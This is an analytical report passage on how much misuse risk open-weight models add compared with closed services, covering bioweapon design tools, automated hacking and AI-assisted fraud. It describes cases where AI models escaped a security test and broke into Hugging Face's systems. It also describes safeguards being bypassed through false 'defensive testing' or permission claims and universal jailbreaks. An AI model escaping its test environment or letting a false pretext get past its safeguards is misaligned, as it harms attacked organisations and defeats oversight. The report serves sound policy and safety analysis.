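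Until recently the difficulty of using these tools gave some protection. A user had to install research software, supply the right data and make sense of the output. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents built on language models can now carry out some of these design workflows by themselves, which lets a wider range of people use the tools. Experts can also test many more designs than before. In two RAND case studies, agents tried to navigate a design tool's code and perform basic operations, though RAND describes these as toy tasks.

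When someone needs a language model to operate an open biological design tool, the provider of a closed language model can still refuse to help or notice a suspicious project. That protection disappears if an open language model can do the job equally well. Releasing a better open language model could therefore raise the risk from design tools that have been public for years, and a test limited to biology questions wouldn't reveal the added risk.

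Even so, a design has to be made and tested. People who already have laboratory skills and equipment can benefit most from a better design, and they are far fewer than novices with a chatbot. Novices are still limited mainly by the laboratory work, as they were in Hong and colleagues' trial. A report on language models that help beginners therefore gives little guidance about the risk of a design model, where the main worry is that a few skilled people could do something worse than before.

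### When a small increase matters

The main argument for caution holds even if open weights add only a little risk. If an epidemic killed 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's estimate, raising the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would cause 2,500 more deaths a year on average. No laboratory trial could rule out an increase that small.

Sceptics reply that nobody has measured the tenth of a point increase in probability. One could assign the same figure to a textbook or a university course, and multiplying it by millions of deaths would make those look unacceptable too. Severity makes a real increase in probability more important, but it isn't evidence of one. That requires showing uplift, meaning that people with the model are more likely to succeed at the real task than they were with the resources they already had.

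Forecasters expect AI to raise the risk of an outbreak by less than it raises laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. A doubling would still be very serious for a harm of this size. But this estimate may also be wrong, because the forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks in the original trial, far above the actual figures.

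The sceptics are right to ask for evidence of uplift, but waiting for a statistically significant result from trials this small would be a mistake, because a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds will usually miss it. The consistent lead in partial progress and the large gains in written work are evidence too. They suggest some uplift, though probably a modest one for beginners using 2025 models.

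The most useful experiment on open weights would repeat the laboratory trial with current models and add a group that uses the best open model already available. No trial so far has included such a group. Comparing the other groups with this one would show how much a new release helps someone who already has the previous one. Including people with some laboratory training would show whether the benefit is larger for those closest to succeeding.

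## Cyberattacks

Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is better established than their ability to help a beginner with the hardest parts of making a biological weapon, which researchers still dispute. By July 2026, both closed and open models had broken into a simulated company network from start to finish without human help. The dispute over cyberattacks is therefore mostly about how well a closed service could keep this ability from criminals.

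Defenders need the same ability as attackers. People who maintain a program search it for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break in. They often also write an exploit, code that uses the flaw, to show that it's serious enough to fix. A criminal takes the same two steps and may send a model the same request.

### Why a filter can't separate defenders from attackers

Suppose 1,000 people ask a service to write an exploit, 50 of them are criminals, and all the requests look alike. A filter that refuses 80% of the requests stops about 40 criminals but turns away about 760 legitimate users. A filter that refuses 10% turns away about 95 legitimate users, but about 45 criminals get the exploit. Because the requests look alike, a filter based only on the request can't stop a larger share of criminals than of legitimate users.

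Real filters do a little better, because some people state a malicious purpose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, tested Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of them. It refused none of 10 other tasks that involved writing exploits for known flaws but stated no malicious purpose, so refusals of this kind don't stop people who simply ask for the code.

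### Checking the person instead of the request

A provider can avoid this choice by checking who is asking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing and didn't offer the model to the public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its models that are best at exploiting flaws.

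A provider that knows its users can let its model refuse fewer requests. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive.

Identity checks can greatly increase the gap in risk between open and closed models. In the earlier hypothetical case of misuse that the provider can't recognise, the closed service stopped only 10% of misusers, and publishing the weights added 40 successes per 1,000 attempts. If identity checks stopped 90% of misusers instead, publishing the weights would add 360.

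Programmes that restrict a model to approved organisations only work while the weights stay private. An approved organisation uses the model on the provider's computers, so the provider can watch for abuse and withdraw access. If every approved organisation had its own copy, one careless or dishonest employee could make it public, much as the first LLaMA models leaked from a group of approved researchers.

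Identity checks have weaknesses. Criminals already trade in stolen access keys for AI services, and an approved user's key would be especially valuable. A short list of approved users also leaves out many honest people, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

### How far behind open models are

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until an open model can match them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, estimates how long that takes by comparing two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

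AISI first used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen suited someone technical who knew little about security, while eight would normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

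AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even at its release. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

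The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help with a step the model occasionally gets right, but not with one it can never do.

Safeguards barely got in the way of AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but seldom for long.

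The results are less informative about attacks on well-defended companies because the simulated network had no staff trying to remove the intruder, no security software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI had only a few simulated networks, so it treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't try to maximize their performance, as a determined attacker would.

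CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models have just improved sharply. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, in which they write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks and Mythos Preview earned 57%.

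Open models then improved quickly. In August 2025, even the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had specially trained for hacking couldn't complete a simulated network attack without hints. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better at cyber tasks than an earlier DeepSeek model. Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they like. The most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

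A few weeks later Z.ai released GLM-5.3. When Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Vonk, *Open weights, no brakes*, 2026). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like these, so it has a reason to emphasise what GLM-5.3 can do. However, others have reached similar conclusions. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

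In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open model to reach this level. Kimi K3.1 Pro got all the way through one of the networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

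| Open model | Weights published | Who tested it, and on what | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Fasano and colleagues, writing exploits | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 4 months |
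| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | AISI, harder networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

These lags depend on the test. GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it further behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

Closed models have also kept improving. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy. A week before AISI published that result, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two closed OpenAI models completed the network in every finished run.

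AISI tested the closed models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the lag reflects the models' capabilities, not how much help a criminal could get from them. A criminal can use Kimi K3.1 Pro without any safeguards but would have to get around those on GPT-6.2 Astra. The best open model may therefore already be more useful to some attackers than the best closed one.

### Few refusals are a developer's choice

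GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The two models differ in their developers' choices about refusals as well as in whether their weights are open, so this result does not isolate the effect of open weights. Z.ai chose to release a model that rarely refuses these tasks. It could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse far more and still published the weights, and a closed provider can offer a model that refuses almost nothing. The result also shows a downside of Anthropic's choice, since its model refused SaferAI's requests even though they were for legitimate safety research.

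An experiment by Epoch AI helps separate the two effects. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser. They described the work to the model as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Their requests didn't trigger any provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's. Z.ai could have blocked the requests on its own service, as Anthropic can on its service, but it didn't.

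How much risk the release of GLM-5.3 added therefore depends heavily on which closed service it is compared with. Publishing the weights added little risk compared with offering the model only through a service like Z.ai's, which let the misuse through anyway. It added much more compared with offering the same model behind strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. Other closed models are less well protected than Claude. The Next Web reports that testers at the non-profit Far.ai got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with hundreds of different universal jailbreaks.

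Open weights make a model's refusals easier to remove. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200, so training the model to refuse more would mainly have held back casual users.

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing related material from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill probably comes from programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. A rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% in Moonshot's tests, so attackers could regain about half of the lost performance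 by switching to that model.

### What monitoring has achieved

The best-known misuse of AI for hacking involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work with little human direction, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The group got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts it identified, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

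Claude's refusals failed in this case because the requests looked like a defender's. Monitoring caught the campaign only after some of the damage was done, but it still ended the group's use of those accounts and allowed victims to be warned. Neither would have happened if the group had run an open model on its own machines. Losing this protection might not have made much difference to the group's eventual success, though, because state-backed hackers have skilled staff and other tools, so their fallback success q is high.

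Monitoring did much less in another case, which *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes. One hacker with questionable skills used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies, and the hacker got around all of them by claiming he had permission. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the case from files on a hacked machine he had been using.

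A closed service should be best at stopping people like this hacker, who relied on the models for skills he seemed to lack. Yet the protection rate for him was effectively zero. Uren argues that he could now do the same with the open model Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. If so, the release of Qwen 3.6 added almost nothing to what he could already do.

The two cases also suggest that providers of closed models could improve monitoring by looking for patterns across sessions. A single request to test a company's website looks ordinary, but a customer who claims to have permission to attack 14 unrelated companies looks suspicious, and the provider can ask for proof of that permission.

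Misuse of open models is harder to see, so the fact that both cases involve closed models doesn't show that criminals prefer them. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a consultant at GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the open model GLM-5.2 to help them. He added that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had seen in real use weren't very good, because few criminals yet had the skill to use models well.

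### What a few months are worth

Delaying the release of a model's weights helps more against cyberattacks than against most other kinds of misuse. If a developer keeps a hacking model closed for six months, defenders with access can use that time to find and patch software flaws. Once everyone has installed a patch, attackers can't exploit that flaw, however good their model is. Keeping an image model closed for six months postpones the abuse but doesn't make its future victims safer.

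The delay helps more when defenders patch faster. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every two months. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, they can still use 250 of the flaws. If defenders instead take a year to fix half, attackers can use about 790.

The early figures from Project Glasswing are closer to the second case. Aspen Digital, a policy group, reports that participants scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. They found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 1,587 as serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told the maintainers about an estimated 530 of these, and the maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

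That count came about seven weeks after Anthropic announced the programme, so maintainers had probably fixed many more flaws by the time GLM-5.3 appeared in August. It also leaves out flaws that large companies fixed in their own software. Even so, the bottleneck had clearly shifted from finding flaws to checking reports and writing patches. Defenders could use a head start better if they had more people to do that work.

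A patch can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix before it reaches users, and anyone who studies the change may be able to work out the flaw it corrects. Ament and colleagues tested this with Firefox. GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing.

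Those figures understate how hard the attack was. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, and spent about as much on Google's Chrome without producing a successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Still, a skilled group could do the expensive preparation once and reuse it for every release.

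A head start can therefore partly backfire, because fixing more flaws with a restricted model means publishing more clues for people with open ones. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This is easier for a browser that updates itself than for equipment whose owner has to install each patch by hand. The US government keeps a list of flaws known to be under attack, and Aspen Digital notes that the median time to fully fix them has risen from 32 days to 43.

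### Defenders who can't use closed services

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. During the emergency, Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because of the dual-use problem. Hugging Face got the help it needed by running GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

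Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He points out that a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't change its own that quickly.

Both have a point, but the Hugging Face case is a better argument for having some capable open models than for publishing every new one. Hugging Face got the help it needed from a model that was months behind the best. If existing open models are good enough for most defensive work, the benefit of the next release, like its risk, is only what it adds beyond those models.

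A closed provider could also have approved Hugging Face in advance. Advance approval would help well-known companies, but a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer might not think of applying until an attack had begun, and might not qualify. Some organisations also can't send sensitive data to another company. A restricted programme can't easily serve these defenders as well as open models do.

Aspen Digital goes further and argues that the US government should focus on getting AI tools to defenders instead of restricting models. It points out that defenders have legitimate access to their own systems and far outnumber attackers. But its own account of Glasswing suggests that more tools for finding flaws would do little for maintainers who already can't keep up. Aspen Digital acknowledges this limit and wants the tools to come with training and people who can check the results.

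Restricting a model also achieves less if people can get similar results without it. Axios noted in June that, even without Mythos, researchers could already find many of the flaws it was finding. Some do this by building software that lets a weaker model run code and keep track of a long task. Attackers can build similar software, which raises their fallback success.

### Why the 2024 judgement no longer holds

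When Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little risk of cyberattacks, attackers already had automated tools that were about as useful as a language model. The best models can now plan and carry out an attack on a small company's network, and a tool that scans for known flaws is a poor substitute for that. These models add much more than earlier ones did to what a low-skilled attacker could otherwise do, so releasing their weights gives up more protection.

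Closed services can also protect against misuse better than they could in 2024, when a provider could do little except filter requests. Filtering barely separates attackers from defenders. Providers now restrict their most capable hacking models to users they have checked, and Claude's safeguards withstood techniques that regularly defeated GLM-5.3's. Publishing the weights of such a model would therefore remove much more protection than publishing Llama 2's did.

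But the gap soon shrinks. In the hypothetical case with identity checks, publishing the weights added 360 successes per 1,000 attempts. If other developers then publish similar models and fallback success rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the gap falls to 90. Successes under the closed service would rise from 240 to 510, so the world would be more dangerous even though keeping this model closed would prevent fewer successful attacks.

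The first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability probably adds substantial risk, while those that follow a few months later probably add much less. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from attackers an unwinnable battle, which is probably right in the long run, given how quickly open models caught up with Mythos Preview. But a four-month delay can still prevent many attacks if defenders patch quickly enough. Nobody has yet measured how many attacks a delay prevented or an open release made possible, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement.

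## Fraud and impersonation

No equivalent of a software patch can protect people against deception. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 per victim, according to FBI figures cited in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). Fraudsters use AI models to write deceptive messages, keep up long conversations and imitate real people's voices and faces. Closed services can detect some of these uses much more easily than others, so the added risk from open weights varies even within fraud.

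### Phishing messages

A phishing message falsely appears to come from someone trustworthy, usually to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password. The provider of a closed model has little evidence to tell whether a request is for phishing. An email inviting a student to apply for a research post can have the same wording whether or not the post exists, and the provider doesn't see who receives it, where the link leads or whether anyone pays. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that most models refused to write anything described as phishing, but wrote the same kind of email when the request didn't mention deception.

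The researchers then ran a trial with 101 people recruited around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that their clicks would be recorded. A generic scam email got 12% of recipients to click. The rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The AI work was all done with closed models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o gathering public information about each person and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the message. The researchers also experimented with the open model Llama 3.1 but didn't send anything it wrote.

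The paper describes the automated emails as 350% better than the generic email, but human experts did just as well without a model. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of 25 percentage points between the experts and the AI.

The clearer advantage was cost. An automated email cost about four cents, while the same work took the researchers 34 minutes per person when they did it by hand for four people. In the gap formula, this mainly raises N, the number of attempts a fraudster can afford. Automation also raises the chance of success for someone who writes badly or doesn't speak the victim's language. But a closed service offers the same saving, so publishing the weights adds risk only by helping people the service would have turned away.

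Heiding and Lermen later sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have clicked on an ordinary scam email. It included models from developers who publish their weights and from developers who don't.

| Developer | Weights | Emails sent | Emails that got a click |
|---|---|---|---|
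| Meta | Open | 91 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 40 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 83 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 22 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 33 | 0 |

About 6% of the emails from the open models got a click, compared with 3% of those from the closed models. With so few clicks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The same researchers sent six models 40 requests each for such emails. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests of at least one type, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, were closed. Someone whom Claude refused could therefore have used another closed service without downloading a model. The fallback success q was high partly because some closed services were lax.

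Several other studies measure opinions about phishing instead of clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared how suspicious people found AI-written and real phishing emails. It didn't test the AI emails on their actual targets because that would have raised ethical problems. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people what they would do with emails containing different amounts of workplace detail. These answers help to compare emails, but they can't be used to estimate the success rate in the formula.

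Email services can also use models to catch phishing emails, whichever model wrote them. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%, which few people would tolerate in an email filter.

### Conversations that last for weeks

Some frauds, unlike phishing emails, depend on trust that takes weeks to build. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend someone online and steer them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in this trade, mostly in compounds in Southeast Asia. Many had been trafficked and forced to do it. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their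 trust, largely by following scripts. They then handed each victim over to senior staff, who took the money.

To find out whether a model could do the trust-building, the researchers had volunteers chat with two strangers for a week. The volunteers didn't know that one stranger was an AI agent built on the closed models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human did. They also reported trusting the AI more.

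The difference in installations is about six people. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and an experienced scammer might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the study is good evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week without most people realising it is a model.

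The closed models' safeguards did little to prevent this. A single instruction made both models pose as human. The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used moderation filters, which flagged none of them. Each message in such a conversation is friendly, and the harm only becomes clear when the scammer asks for money. As with hacking, patterns across a whole account would reveal more, because few honest customers tell many strangers the same life story at once.

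Gangs had not yet automated the whole conversation when Gressel and colleagues did their interviews. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Automating a friendship that lasts weeks costs more than generating phishing emails at four cents each, because it takes hundreds of replies and the model has to process a record of the earlier conversation for each one.

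In scams that rely on long conversations, the low price of open models could matter more than the removal of their filters. In AISI's hacking tests, one attempt with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much as one with an older closed model. A similar saving might make automated conversations cheaper than coerced workers. Open weights would account for only part of that saving, though, because a developer could offer the same low price through a closed service. That part is what fraudsters save because several companies compete to host the model, or because they run it themselves.

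### What providers see and what bans achieve

Most of the fraud that AI companies report is familiar fraud done faster. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam in Eastern Europe that used Claude to make clumsy English sound native. Later that year, Anthropic (2025) reported cases involving a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and a service for creating synthetic identities.

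Some operations have automated more of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its social media advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then took over with help from ChatGPT and pressed the men for increasingly large payments. Judging by their prompts, the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

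When OpenAI bans a scam network, the scammers lose their OpenAI accounts but keep their staff, their victims' contact details and their bank accounts. OpenAI found that large scam centres usually try to start again and change their behaviour to avoid detection. No company has published an estimate of how many victims its bans saved, so the effect of bans on the protection rate is unknown.

Bans may achieve more when companies share what they learn. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which the company found after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed further leads to other companies and the authorities. Account records can also connect a user to a crime elsewhere. In one case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had reportedly registered for ChatGPT with an email address also used to send phishing messages.

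As with hacking, these reports can't show whether criminals prefer closed models, because each company sees only its own users. OpenAI learned that a Chinese influence operation used locally run models only because someone involved also used ChatGPT to edit the operation's status reports. A gang with an account may do part of its work with other models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases, which include a network of fake dating apps, are the most notable and not typical.

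Gressel and colleagues avoid the first problem because they interviewed scammers instead of relying on a provider's records. Starting in late 2024, they asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Most of the workers reached it through software that hides a user's location. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear makes sense for a service hosted in China but not for a Chinese model run on one's own computer, so the managers either didn't know the difference or didn't want the trouble of running a model themselves.

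This is the best available evidence that closed services dominated fraud of this kind in 2024 and 2025. But it comes from compounds in one region, and the researchers found many of their interviewees through charities that help survivors. It may not apply to lone fraudsters or reflect what gangs have done since open models improved.

Fraudsters can also use models through another company's software, without dealing with the model's developer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates organised crime, worked with the Associated Press to examine software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One program combined translation into more than 100 languages with a role-playing chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Another sent automatic replies across 15 messaging platforms. A related tool, which monitored the workers, drew on more than 20 American, Chinese and French models. The developer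 of a closed model may see only the software company's account, and the company can switch to another model if it loses access.

Running a model locally adds little to text fraud for most people, because closed services already give them what they need. Customisation may help large gangs more, but how much is unknown. Heiding and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for phishing would require its weights or an openly available model. They didn't try it, and their emails from an ordinary closed model already matched those written by experts.

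The main attraction of open models for a big operation is probably that it can't be banned from using them. On a hosted service, its volume makes it easy to notice, and it loses working time whenever its accounts are closed. A ban also comes too late if the operation has already moved the work to a local model. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban didn't affect the finished system because it ran on local models. A scam centre could likewise build its system with a hosted model and run it on local ones.

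### Cloned voices and faces

A voice-cloning provider can check a speaker's identity in a way that a text provider can't, because the customer has to upload a recording of the person to be cloned. The provider could ask that person to read out a new sentence and check that the voices match. An impostor would find this much harder to get past than a text filter, and it would take honest customers cloning their own voice only a minute.

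The one systematic comparison of voice cloning companies, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. When the researchers used existing recordings of a colleague, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI also had somewhat better checks, but the researchers found weaknesses in both. That May, Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee that many of the services also didn't collect identifying information from customers.

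These companies may have improved since then, but at the time, four of the six probably stopped almost no one who was willing to tick a box. They could still have closed an account after a complaint or given its records to the police, but a fraudster may need only one convincing recording.

An open speech model can come with a consent check, but users can remove it. The developer can't take the model back either, as Microsoft found with *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft published this model, which can produce up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it announced that it had removed the code because people had used the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft didn't say what they had done, so the case doesn't prove fraud, though Microsoft warns on its own page that such speech could be used for impersonation and fraud.

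At first Microsoft said it would keep the project disabled until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible", which was never achievable because other people already had the files. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that a volunteer had saved the code and put copies of the models on Hugging Face. The day after Microsoft's announcement, the same volunteer promised unofficial code for fine-tuning the model. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* is a copy of a larger version, adapted to work with Transformers, one of the most widely used AI software libraries.

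The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft's page marks the demonstration of its smaller speech generator as disabled but still links to the weights. Removing the code and the demonstration probably put off some casual users, who would have had to look for a volunteer's copy.

How much an open speech model adds to the risk of fraud depends on how well the alternatives work. Suppose 1,000 impostors each plan one call, and a speech service's strict consent check stops 900 of them. With that service's model, 20% of those 900 calls would have succeeded, or 180. If the 900 can switch to a rival that only asks them to tick a box, and 19% of their calls succeed, they already have 171 successes, so publishing the strict service's model adds 9. If every commercial service had a strict check and the best remaining tool worked only 5% of the time, they would have 45 successes, and publishing the model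 would add 135.

Requiring better checks would therefore widen the gap for voice, but it would still be worthwhile because fewer impostors would succeed overall. The benefit would be smaller now than it would have been before good open speech models appeared, since impostors could turn to copies of models such as VibeVoice.

Running a model locally matters more for voice than for text because it lets a fraudster avoid a check that could work well. Customisation matters less than it may seem, because fraudsters want to copy a particular voice and commercial services already sell that. Being safe from bans helps little if a fraudster needs only one recording, though it would help a gang that clones hundreds of voices.

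Most of the long-scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they routinely used synthetic media, including short video calls in which software replaced the caller's face. These calls reassure victims who want proof that their new friend exists. Because the friend is usually an invented person, a gang can also use a human stand-in for the call, and some did. Cloning technology adds most to frauds that imitate a particular person the victim knows, such as a grandson, because a stand-in cannot pass as that person.

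### Getting paid

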